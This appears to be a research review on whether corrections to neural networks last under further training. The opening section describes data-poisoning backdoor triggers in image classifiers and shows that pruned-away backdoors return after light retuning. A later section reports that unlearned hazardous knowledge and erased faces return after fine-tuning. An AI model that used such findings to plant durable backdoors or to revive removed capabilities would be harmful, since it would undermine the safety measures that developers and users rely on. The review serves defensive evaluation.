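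*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more informative test on image classifiers, with a planted trigger as the artifact. A backdoor is a hidden rule an attacker puts into a model by tampering with its training data. The model classifies ordinary images normally but assigns any image with a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class the attacker has chosen. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images the model assigns to that class. It is close to a measure of reliance on the trigger, because adding the trigger leaves the rest of the image largely unchanged.

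The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Min and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which up to 10% of the images carried one of four kinds of trigger. They then repaired the classifiers with five published methods, including adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which removes the units most sensitive to small harmful changes in their weights. To test the repairs, they "retuned" each classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images, at most ten of which carried the trigger.

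In the four CIFAR-10 settings where 5% or 10% of the training images carried the trigger, attack success averaged about 82% after ANP and retuning. The other repairs, which fine-tune the model's weights, mostly failed too, so the weakness is not limited to pruning.

### Two comparisons that held

Unlike Lo and colleagues, Min and colleagues also put two other kinds of model through the same retuning. One had been trained on clean data, without the trigger. The other had learned the trigger and then undergone what they call exact purification, in which they added the real trigger to 10% of a set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger.

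| Trigger | ANP, before retuning | ANP, after retuning | Clean model, after retuning | Exact repair, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a corner | 4.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 0.3% | 54.9% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| Pattern that differs by image | 0.4% | 82.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Trigger on correctly labelled images | 0.9% | 97.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

A handful of triggered images is not enough to teach clean models the rule from scratch, so the pruned models must have retained some of what they learned about the trigger in their first training. The experiment by Lo and colleagues lacked this comparison with clean models.

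The exactly repaired models had also learned the trigger, yet on average they regained no more than the clean ones. This means that a model that has once learned a trigger will not always relearn it quickly, whatever the repair. However, the exactly repaired models had spent 20 epochs learning to give triggered images their correct labels, so they may have resisted the retuning because they had learned to ignore the trigger, not because every trace of it was gone. Min and colleagues link the difference between repairs to how far each one moves the weights from those of the compromised model.

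A low attack success rate before retuning did not show whether a trigger would stay removed. With 10% triggered training images, ANP reduced the rate for the trigger on correctly labelled images to 0.00%, but retuning raised it to 91.4%. In another case, pruning removed the trigger durably, as far as this test could detect. With 1% triggered training images, attack success for the faint noise was 0.8% after ANP and retuning, below the clean model's 2.8%. After each of the three other repairs that had removed this trigger, retuning brought it back to a rate above 95%.

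The size of the gap also depends on the number of triggered images, which Min and colleagues kept small because a clean model would otherwise learn the trigger too. They note that for the corner patch, using ten triggered images instead of five would significantly raise a clean model's attack success. The pruned model does relearn this trigger more easily, but a clean model may need only a few more images to reach similar attack success. Testing with different numbers of triggered images would show how large the difference is.

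### How far a trigger resembles a watermark

The usual kind of trigger comes with a wrong label. If a picture of a dog carries the trigger and the label "aeroplane", nothing else in the picture supports that label, so a repaired classifier's error on it is large. The return of a shortcut depends on the correlation between the artifact and the remaining error, so each such image strongly increases reliance on the trigger. A watermarked portrait of a smiling person has the right label, and a corrected classifier will often get it right from the mouth alone. Each portrait then increases reliance on the watermark only slightly, but almost every portrait in the biased data has this effect, whereas at most ten images contributed in the retuning of CIFAR-10 models. It is hard to say in advance whether many weak contributions or a few strong ones would restore more reliance.

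The data also differ in whether they contain counterexamples. Every image with a conventional trigger has the attacker's label, whereas 2% of the smiling faces in Delzer and Bender's portrait experiment had the faint watermark. Such exceptions penalise a network that relies entirely on the watermark.

The trigger on correctly labelled images most resembles a natural artifact because it appears only on pictures that really belong to the chosen class, much as a stock agency's watermark may appear mainly on pictures of apples. ANP did no better against this trigger. Min and colleagues tested three architectures with two proportions of triggered data, and attack success after retuning ranged from 71% to 98%.

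The control model might learn a natural artifact faster than it learned in these tests, though, because a network trained on ordinary photographs probably already has detectors for colours, lettering and backgrounds, even if it has never used them as shortcuts. That would narrow the gap between the control and a corrected model because the artifact was easy for both to learn, not because the correction was better.

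Exact repair looks impractical for backdoors because a defender rarely knows the trigger. But an engineer who has pruned the units that respond to a watermark knows the watermark, and may be able to paste it onto images of every class and train on those. Given the results of Min and colleagues, this is an obvious repair to compare with pruning.

### Pruned classifiers on biased images

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, came closer to the natural case by pruning image classifiers that had learned a shortcut and then fine-tuning them on the same biased data. One task was to recognise handwritten digits, where each digit had its own colour in 95% to 99.5% of the training images. Others used photographs of faces in which gender predicted age or hair colour.

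They first train a network in a way that exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut, and treat the training images it gets wrong as likely counterexamples. They then take a second, normally trained network, freeze its weights, and learn a probability of keeping each one. While learning these probabilities, they give the counterexamples extra influence and encourage the network to represent images of the same class alike, whatever their colour. They set weights with a probability below one half to zero and train the rest further. Unlike unit pruning, this method removes single connections.

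Retraining normally gives counterexamples the same extra weight, so it also opposes the bias. But one experiment on coloured digits, with 1% counterexamples, also retrained a pruned network with the ordinary loss. The table gives accuracy on test images with a balanced mix of digits and colours.

| Network | Final training | Accuracy on balanced images |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | Ordinary loss | 43.1% |
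| Pruned | Ordinary loss | 50.3% |
| Unpruned | Extra weight on counterexamples | 73.2% |
| Pruned | Extra weight on counterexamples | 84.8% |

After ordinary retraining on biased data, pruning improved accuracy by about seven percentage points, but the network still misclassified half of the balanced images. The shortcut could have returned through the connections that pruning left in place, or pruning could have never removed much of it. Park and colleagues don't report the accuracy straight after pruning, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart. They do give a picture, though no measurement, of the network's internal representations of digits after pruning and before any retraining, on data with 0.5% counterexamples. The representations are grouped by class, which suggests that pruning had some effect of its own.

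The much better result in the last row doesn't show whether the shortcut returned in the other pruned network either. Extra weight on counterexamples raised the unpruned network's accuracy by 30 points and the pruned network's by 34.5. Nearly all of the difference between the two pruned networks could therefore come from the help this training gives any network, even if the shortcut never returned.

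Park and colleagues did not directly measure reliance on the shortcut before and after retraining, which they could have done by recolouring the test digits. Balanced accuracy, like worst-group accuracy, is only an indirect sign of that reliance. The absolute scores also depend heavily on the optimiser. For this comparison they deliberately chose one that gives lower accuracy. With their usual optimiser, an unpruned network trained with the ordinary loss scored 81.7% on the same data.

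### What biased data reward

Park and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why biased data are a poor guide to what should be pruned. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. One valid feature always equals it, and each of D artifact features equals it with probability p. A linear classifier has already learned a weight for every feature. Let π₀ be the probability of keeping the valid feature's weight, πᵢ the probability of keeping the weight of artifact i, and αᵢ the size of that artifact's weight relative to the valid one. The classifier's error rate is then at most

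2 exp(−2(π₀ + (2p − 1) Σ αᵢπᵢ)² / (1 + 4 Σ αᵢ²))

In biased data p is above one half, so keeping the artifact weights makes the bracket larger and the bound smaller. In balanced data p is one half and 2p − 1 is zero, so the artifact weights drop out of the bracket and keeping them brings no benefit. A procedure that uses only biased data cannot detect this. Consistent with this argument, an earlier pruning method that chose its weights using the ordinary loss reached 80.4% on the coloured digits with 1% of counterexamples, slightly below the unpruned network's 81.7%.

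In the same model, if pruning sets a shortcut's weight to zero once and training continues, the weight eventually returns to the level it would have reached without pruning. Park and colleagues use an exponential loss, which, like cross-entropy, never reaches zero. Under this loss, an artifact's weight tends towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.5 when p is 0.95 and 2.3 when p is 0.99. Their proof assumes that the weight starts above zero, but under the equation they derive, a weight of exactly zero also rises towards this level.

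The artifact's weight returns at a rate proportional to e⁻ʷ, where w is the weight on the valid feature. Raising w from 1 to 4 slows the return about twentyfold, so a network that already relies heavily on the valid feature may change little during a short round of fine-tuning. The weight on the valid feature also keeps growing, which eventually reduces the artifact's relative influence, but the growth is logarithmic, and when the bias is strong the reduction is too slow to help in practice. A mask that holds the artifact's weight at zero would prevent the return in this model because the artifact can affect the output only through that weight, whereas in a deep network it can do so through many weights.

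### Shortcuts spread over several layers

How many weights can use the artifact depends partly on where the network stores it. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) treats shortcuts as prunable within a single layer. The method finds the neurons that contribute most to a language model's answers on a small set of multiple-choice questions, then uses accuracy on the same set to decide which layer to prune and how heavily. Unlike the method of Lo and colleagues, it targets actual shortcuts, and it works on larger models. However, it prunes instead of fine-tuning, so better answers after pruning don't show whether the shortcut would return during later training.

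For image classifiers, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that pruning one layer is enough. The study retrained parts of networks on data with and without a shortcut. It found that earlier layers were mainly responsible for encoding the shortcut feature and later layers for forgetting the valid one, though the exact division varied with the data and the architecture. Pruning units near the output could therefore leave the shortcut encoded in earlier layers, where further training can use it again, and pruning the early units that detect the shortcut would not by itself restore the valid features that the later layers had lost.

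The study also found that when the earlier layers were trained only on clean data, the final layers relied more on valid features and the classifier resisted shortcuts better. But those networks had a higher error rate on test data in which the shortcut always held.

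## Do projected and debiased models stay corrected on biased data?

A projected classifier should keep its correction better than a pruned one, because training can regrow pruned weights but can't remove a projection that stays in the network as a fixed step. This holds at least while the layers before the projection stay frozen. Delzer and Bender ran the closest test on images, and their correction included a short round of training on biased data. They report accuracy only from before the correction and after this training, so their results don't show whether any reliance returned during the training.

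### Nine projected image classifiers

The smile classifier was one of nine networks that Delzer and Bender corrected, across five tasks. The simplest task uses artificial images in which the class depends on the brightness of a small red square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Another task is distinguishing blond people from others, with gender as the shortcut. The two medical tasks are detecting breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals with different colour casts, and classifying ovarian follicles as primordial or growing. A follicle's stage should be judged by its layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is a shortcut.

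Every task except the follicle task had two sets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric set, 98% of each class had the artifact value typical of that class, as in the smile portraits. In the asymmetric set, only one class had this skew, and the other was split evenly between the artifact values. The follicle images kept their natural bias, with 83% of the primordial follicles small and 80% of the growing ones large.

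The table gives test accuracy before the correction and after P-ClArC with fine-tuning.

| Task | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% → 78.6% | 1.8% → 37.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% → 85.2% | 12.0% → 63.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% → 65.9% | 7.3% → 27.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% → 65.6% | 1.0% → 14.3% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% → 74.4% | 38.2% → 38.8% |
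| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% → 77.1% | 40.6% → 55.8% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3% → 72.1% | 9.2% → 62.6% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% → 81.5% | 42.1% → 65.3% |
| Follicles | 72.5% → 76.6% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

Each correction method received only the flawed network and its original data, so the fine-tuning after the projection used biased images. This fine-tuning lasted at most 25 epochs and, according to the procedure Delzer and Bender describe, changed only the layers after the projection. Average group accuracy was higher afterwards in all nine cases. Brief training on biased data did not cancel the correction under these protective conditions.

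Fine-tuning may still have weakened the correction. On the asymmetric portraits, worst-group accuracy ended at only 14.3%, so either the projection missed much of the watermark or fine-tuning restored some of the reliance. Delzer and Bender kept the version of each network that had the best average group accuracy on the validation images. If reliance had started to return after ten epochs, this rule would have favoured a version from before then. They also did not test the same fine-tuning and selection without a projection, though these steps alone might have raised group accuracy.

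Most of the small groups had only two validation images, so validation accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy. In the asymmetric hair task, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it after layer 6. With so few counterexamples, an engineer could easily miss the return of shortcut reliance.

Reusing the original training images may also have made the test easier to pass. Seven of the nine uncorrected networks classified every training image correctly, including counterexamples they had memorised. Further training changes such a network little because little error remains. When Delzer and Bender retrained only the last layer on small balanced sets, most networks already classified those images perfectly, so their weights barely moved. Adding a projection probably disturbs some memorised answers, but new images from the same source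 would probably produce more error, and so train the network more strongly to use the watermark again.

A related method, right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the network with an extra loss term, λ(∇f · v)², which penalises the output's sensitivity to the artifact's direction v. It leaves no fixed step in the network. On eight of the nine datasets, RR-ClArC gave higher average group accuracy than P-ClArC, including 80.5% against 65.6% on the asymmetric portraits. But the penalty was active throughout fine-tuning, which in some cases lasted more than 200 epochs. If the owner later trains the network with an ordinary loss, nothing will penalise sensitivity to the watermark's direction. RR-ClArC's correction could therefore be less durable than P-ClArC's, even where it is larger at first, but Delzer and Bender did not test this.

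### Language models that learned a new task

In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) followed corrected versions of seven small language models through later training. The models are from the BERT family, which learn by filling in missing words. The shortcut was gender, which can help a model guess someone's occupation.

They corrected every model in three ways, each with an additional round of training. The first uses an orthogonal projection to remove gender information from the hidden layers. Unlike the projection in P-ClArC, this one changes the weights through training and doesn't remain as a fixed step that would block the gender direction later. The second trains on text with the gendered words swapped, so that doctors are "she" as often as "he". The third increases dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may disrupt unwanted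 associations between words.

All three methods lowered bias on general tests, which check whether a model finds stereotyped sentences more probable than their opposites. Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three tasks, with a separate measure of gender bias for each:

- For predicting occupations from biographies, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women.
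- For rating the similarity of sentences, they compared how close the model placed "A nurse is walking" to "A man is walking" and to "A woman is walking".
- For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they compared the model's answers on sentences with male and female words, where the correct answer was always that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other.

The last two come closer to measuring reliance because they vary only the gender in a sentence, whereas the biographies of men and women differ in many other ways.

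After fine-tuning, the debiased models generally had lower bias scores than the originals on the similarity task, but higher ones on the occupation and inference tasks. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the similarity task differed because it had only 5,700 training examples, against about 251,000 for occupations and 393,000 for inference, and so needed fewer training steps.

They also tracked two of the models, saving a copy every 500 steps up to step 5,500. Bias scores rose on all three tasks for both the original and debiased models. In some cases the debiased model had the higher bias score even early in training.

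This counts as a return because the models came to depend on gender after a correction meant to prevent it, but it isn't evidence of a residue. The only comparison is with the original model, which had also learned the stereotypes. Without a control model that hadn't learned them, the new data could explain the whole return. Some increase in the gap between men and women is also expected, because each task needs a new output layer. A classifier that can't yet tell nurses from surgeons treats men and women much the same, so a gap can appear only as it learns the task.

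Kaneko and colleagues blame the new data, and show that male words outnumber female ones in all three training sets, most strongly in the inference data. The tasks rank in the same order by this imbalance as by the number of models in which debiasing increased bias, but with only three tasks, the match could easily be chance. The training they describe also rewarded correct labels, not correct guesses of missing words, so a surplus of male words could matter only if gender was linked to the labels. They did not measure that link, without which gender could not serve as a shortcut.

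Low bias on the general tests did not reliably predict how a model would behave after fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues compared three general scores with the three task scores after fine-tuning across 28 original and debiased models. Only one of the nine rank correlations (0.38) was statistically significant.

One reason may be that a small addition to a model can change its general scores while leaving the original weights unchanged. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) froze BERT and trained small inserted modules on text with swapped gender words. The modules amounted to less than 0.3% of the model's parameters, and the frozen weights kept everything they had encoded about gender. The modules lowered the share of cases in which BERT preferred the stereotype from 60.3% to 56.0%, where 50% would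 mean no preference. Training every weight lowered it to 56.4%. Xie and Lukasiewicz also tested a method that projects gender out of sentence representations. It lowered the same score only to 59.4%, but on another test it lowered the share from 57.3% to 52.3%, so how well projection appears to work depends on the test.

### Did any of the correction carry over?

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2021) that the benefits of debiasing carry over to fine-tuned models. Kaneko and colleagues reply that this result came from one model and two datasets, both about gender stereotypes. That is a good reason not to generalise from the result, but it doesn't refute it. Kaneko and colleagues themselves tracked only two models through training, and their tasks also concern gender.

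The two groups also emphasise different comparisons. A debiased model can become more biased during fine-tuning and still end up less biased than an uncorrected model given the same training. The rising scores show that fine-tuning undoes at least part of the correction, but not necessarily all of it.

In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) debiased two models by swapping gendered words, then fine-tuned them alongside uncorrected versions. Higher values for their bias scores in the table mean more gender bias.

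| Model and task | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, debiased | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inference | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.795 | 0.751 |
| BERT, similarity | 0.197 | 0.184 | 0.507 | 0.473 |
| BERT, occupation | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.722 | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa, inference | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| RoBERTa, similarity | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.578 | 0.518 |
| RoBERTa, occupation | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.691 | 0.647 |

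The debiased model ended with 5% to 40% less bias in all six comparisons, which suggests that some of the correction survived. But it was also less accurate in all six, and a classifier that has learned its task less well may have picked up less of the shortcut for that reason. When Liu and colleagues shortened BERT's debiasing from 150 epochs to 25, its accuracy on occupations recovered to 0.708 and its bias rose to 0.015. Both figures moved closer to those of the uncorrected model, so damage from debiasing could explain part of the apparent benefit.

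These results look better than those of Kaneko and colleagues, perhaps because less training on biased data leaves more of the correction in place. Liu and colleagues used at most 20,000 training examples for occupations and inference, while the earlier experiments used hundreds of thousands. But the two groups also debiased their models differently, so this explanation is a guess.

Liu and colleagues also tested iterative nullspace projection, the language method most like P-ClArC. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect gender in the sentence representation, then projects out the direction the classifier uses. On the occupation task it worked fairly well with RoBERTa, but BERT ended with a bias score of 0.038, twice that of the uncorrected model. The bias may have returned after the projection, or the projection may have done harm from the start, as in the profession example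 of Kumar and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report only the finished classifier's score, which fits either explanation.

### The new data pull from both sides

Liu and colleagues also varied the new data to see how it and the starting model together determine the final bias. They fine-tuned original and debiased BERT models on inference (with two datasets) and toxic comment detection. In one set of runs, they used 10,000 examples and varied the share containing female words from none to all. In another, they left out female words and varied the number of examples from 100 to 10,000. They measured bias with StereoSet, a general test of preference for stereotypes on which a score of 50 means no preference.

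Fine-tuning made the debiased model more biased in most cases, raising its bias score to at most about 55. The smallest datasets changed its score little. The uncorrected model, however, became less biased on two of the three datasets. The new data were biased, but less so than the original model, so fine-tuning on them tended to raise the debiased model's score and lower the uncorrected model's.

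From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that a debiased model's bias before fine-tuning is an approximate lower bound on its bias afterward, as long as the new data are biased. Fine-tuning on such data can at best preserve the correction. They present this as an observation, not a theorem, and it needn't hold for balanced data, which can reduce reliance on a shortcut. Their experiment varied how often female words appeared, not how well gender predicted the label. A dataset can mention men and women equally often and still link each to a different label. The results therefore don't show how the speed of return depends on the strength of a shortcut.

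### Holding debiased attention heads in place

Liu and colleagues attribute the return of shortcut reliance mainly to forgetting, in which fine-tuning overwrites the changes made by debiasing. To counter this, they penalise changes to the parts of the model that debiasing had improved. They focus on attention heads, the components of a transformer that pass information between words.

To find the heads that promote stereotypes, they give the model prompts such as "The nurse is great" and compare its preference for "he" or "she" as the next word with its preference when "man" replaces "nurse". They estimate how much of the difference passes through each head, before and after debiasing. A head counts as successfully debiased if its effect has fallen. Fine-tuning then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty, which in simplified form is

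γ Σ cₖ‖θₖ − θₖ*‖²

The sum runs over the successfully debiased heads. For each head k, θₖ is its current weights and θₖ* is its weights just after debiasing. γ sets the strength of the penalty, and cₖ is larger for heads that matter more to accuracy on the new task. To estimate cₖ, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the weights and learn how much each head can tolerate, treating heads that tolerate less noise as more important.

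The table gives BERT's StereoSet scores after fine-tuning. Straight after debiasing, the score was 53.20.

| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Debiased heads held in place |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 54.53 | 53.55 |
| Inference | 54.94 | 53.96 |
| Occupation | 54.78 | 54.67 |

The penalty prevented about three quarters of the rise on the similarity task and over half on the inference task, but only 7% on the occupation task. Yet the bias score specific to the occupation task improved the most, from 0.013 to 0.003. This is another sign that general and task-specific scores measure different things. Accuracy was up to 1.3 percentage points lower than the debiased model's, which was already lower than the uncorrected model's.

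The penalty helped, but this doesn't prove that forgetting was the cause, because keeping weights close to their corrected values slows any change in them, including the learning of a new association from biased data. The heads' measured effects also suggest that fine-tuning did not simply reverse the correction. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern across heads differed between the pretrained model, the debiased model and its fine-tuned versions. One head with a strong effect in the pretrained model had a weaker one in every fine-tuned version. At least some of the renewed bias probably took a different path through the network than it had in the pretrained model.

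This problem may also arise for models with several billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it doesn't, because people tend to give such models instructions instead of fine-tuning them, but developers do train large models further. When they do, a projection written into a language model's weights can lose much of its effect, as the refusal experiment by Glass and colleagues showed in 2026. That experiment doesn't show how fast a biased association would return, because refusing harmful requests is not a shortcut.

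### How many images does it take?

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied nearly the reverse problem in image classifiers, asking when new data override a bias from earlier training. They trained one ResNet-50 to recognise gender in CelebA portraits and, as controls, others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to recognise other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between how often the network wrongly reported the attribute in women and in men.

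With 1,024 fine-tuning images, models that started from the gender network were no more biased than those that started from the controls on seven of eleven attributes. They were more biased on the other four: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky found that the starting network mattered more when gender and the attribute were strongly correlated in the new data, and when the attribute had low salience, meaning that it was harder to learn than gender. In a regression, the estimated effects were 2.19 for correlation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide because the regression used only 22 observations on eleven attributes, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

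The number of fine-tuning images also mattered. The gender network and the control were about equally biased after roughly 512 images for earrings, and after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which correlate more strongly with gender and are harder to recognise.

The gender network had learned to detect gender, but not to use it to predict earrings or bags under the eyes. Its higher bias on small datasets therefore suggests that a network learns a new shortcut more easily when it already detects the feature involved. A projected classifier is in a similar position, because its early layers still detect the watermark. But the comparison with the controls is imperfect, since they had also trained on portraits and may have learned something about gender.

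The findings suggest that biased data would override a correction when the artifact predicts the label well and is easier to learn than the valid feature. Fine-tuning then favors reliance on the artifact, and this reliance returns faster if the network's detector for the artifact survived the correction. The smile portraits meet both conditions, because the watermark nearly always matches the label and is much simpler than the shape of a mouth. Delzer and Bender's results also fit this pattern, since their uncorrected networks relied almost entirely on the watermark but less on gender, a more complex shortcut.

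Small changes in the new data may greatly affect a model's bias. In one CelebA experiment, Wang and Russakovsky raised the share of women among the images with an attribute from 20% to 30%. This nearly halved the bias of a network that started from a biased model, without lowering its performance. Adding counterexamples to an update might also protect a correction, though they did not test this on corrected networks.

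All of these results come from networks in which every layer could change. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that this is why their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues, who froze some layers and found that inherited biases persisted even when the new data lacked them. Freezing layers should also help a correction persist, but it preserves the detector in the early layers.

If the owner of the corrected smile classifier fine-tunes all its layers on several thousand new portraits, the correction may therefore make little difference, and the classifier will rely on the watermark as much as training on the biased data leads it to. A fixed projection could slow the return of this reliance, but Wang and Russakovsky did not use one. With only a few hundred new portraits, the classifier's starting weights should still affect the result, including any watermark detector that survived the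 correction.

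## What do relearning tests of machine unlearning show?

If a model still has a watermark detector after a correction, a little more training may reveal it. Researchers in machine unlearning use the same idea to check whether they have really removed what a model learned from certain data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on part of its data. That part, called the forget set, might be one person's records, a copyrighted book or every picture of one class.

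The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining usually takes too much compute, so most methods adjust the existing weights and only approximate the retrained model. Gradient ascent, a common choice, updates the weights to raise the loss on the forget set.

A relearning test trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the forgotten material comes back. The natural control is a model retrained without that material and then given the same extra training. If the unlearned model recovers more than the control, it had retained some of the material. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, but a careful choice of training data can partly replace this control.

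### Recovering what the new data leave out

The simplest relearning test trains the model on the forget set again. Its result is ambiguous, because a model that had never seen the material would learn it too. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, avoided this problem by training the unlearned model on one part of the forget set and testing it on the other. If the model gives an answer that the retraining data don't contain, that answer was almost certainly still in the weights after unlearning.

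Hu and colleagues ran one of their tests on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They used gradient ascent to make a small language model, Phi-1.5, forget 200 items about ten of these authors. For each author, they picked one book, held out the items naming it for the test, and retrained the model on some of the other items. Before unlearning, the model could complete a list of one author's books with the title "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, it answered "Tensor Law". After retraining on items that mentioned only another of his books, it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. A model that had never seen this invented title would have almost no chance of producing it.

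They ran a similar test on the Harry Potter novels with a larger model, Llama-2-7b, leaving every sentence with "Hermione" or "Granger" out of the retraining text. In both tests the missing words came back in more than 70% of cases after light unlearning, and less often after more unlearning. The Harry Potter result is weaker evidence of residue, because Llama 2 had probably been trained on text about Hermione before the experiment began. A model that skipped the researchers' own Harry Potter text might therefore also produce her name.

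Relearning can also occur with data from outside the forget set. Hu and colleagues made a model forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, then retrained it on general public information that contained none of the answers. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the original model's answers at 5.9 on average. The rating fell to 1.7 after unlearning with one form of gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after retraining. Some of this rise may be regained fluency, since the unlearned model's sample answer is garbled text that any further training on normal prose might improve.

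A smaller experiment shows how recovery depends on the strength of the original association. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" between one and seven times. They applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared. The table gives the share of 100 test prompts on which the model produced the pair again.

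| Retraining steps | Pair had appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the association between them. As retraining made "Anthony" more likely, "Mark" became more likely too. If image classifiers behave similarly, the link between the label and a watermark that matched it in 98% of the portraits would be among the easier ones to revive.

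Almost any retraining brought the pair back on a small share of the prompts. Retraining on gibberish did so on 9% of them, and retraining on lists of women's names did so on 20%. These small effects matter for relearning tests because they show that a model can regain what it had unlearned from unrelated data.

### Shared wording or shared topic?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that retraining on text worded like the test questions brings back forgotten facts better than retraining on text about the same subject. They used TOFU again, with Llama-2-7b-chat and three unlearning methods, and tested whether the model could give the full names of the ten forgotten authors. One retraining set held other questions about these authors, such as where they were born. A second set asked for full names in nearly the same words as the test, but for authors the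 model was meant to remember.

Under all three methods, the questions about other authors' names restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the forgotten authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, training on other authors' names brought forgotten names back within a few updates, while training on questions about the forgotten authors brought back none, even though some of those questions contain the very name that the model should recover. This result suggests that unlearning had mostly blocked a way of answering and left much of the stored name intact. Yoon and colleagues also compared gradients and found that training on questions with similar wording moves the unlearned model's weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten items.

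They call this syntactic similarity, but they measure it by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. Two questions that share a template also share many words, so the measure doesn't isolate grammar.

Yoon and colleagues also found that the topic of the retraining text matters much less than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested. BLUR reported that texts closer to the forgotten topic restored more. But the texts differed in length, and the benchmark trained on each for one full pass, so some models received more updates than others. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of closer texts disappeared. On Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about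 the characters.

Given this finding, either the authors or the question format could have brought back the title "Le Petit Sultan", since the retraining items shared both with the test items. The result is still equally strong evidence of residue, because the retraining data didn't contain the title. But the finding makes it harder to trust a test in which nothing is recovered. Someone who had retrained only on questions about the forgotten authors would have wrongly concluded that the authors' names were gone.

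### Erased faces come back

Text-to-image diffusion models turn random noise into a picture that fits a written prompt. Developers sometimes erase a concept, such as a real person's face, from one of these models, and users then fine-tune the model for their own purposes. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested how this ordinary fine-tuning affects the erasure.

In one task, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with each of seven published methods, then fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds, then fine-tuned on pictures of other things, such as roses and lobsters. The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the erased celebrity or object in the model's pictures.

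| Erasure method | Celebrities, before → after fine-tuning | Objects, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

A model can't learn what a hundred celebrities look like from pictures of ten others, so most of these methods had left the faces in the weights. SalUn had barely erased the objects to begin with. However, the fine-tuning pictures were generated. If the original model produced them, training on them may have moved the weights back towards their earlier state. Photographs might have a weaker effect.

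Recovery doesn't take much training. In one case with MACE, erased celebrities reappeared after 20 steps on 250 pictures. With ESD, recovery increased sharply with the number of erased concepts, though Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no such trend for the other six methods. Recovery also depends on the concept. Iron Man, erased in a separate task, appeared in at most 37% of the pictures after fine-tuning.

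UCE hardly changed. It calculates a direct edit to the weights that link words to image features, so that a celebrity's name produces a more general concept such as "a person". This result doesn't prove that the faces are gone. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned models on the erased concept itself and found that concepts often returned after light training, with both UCE and ESD. This test is more ambiguous, because the new training can teach the concept again.

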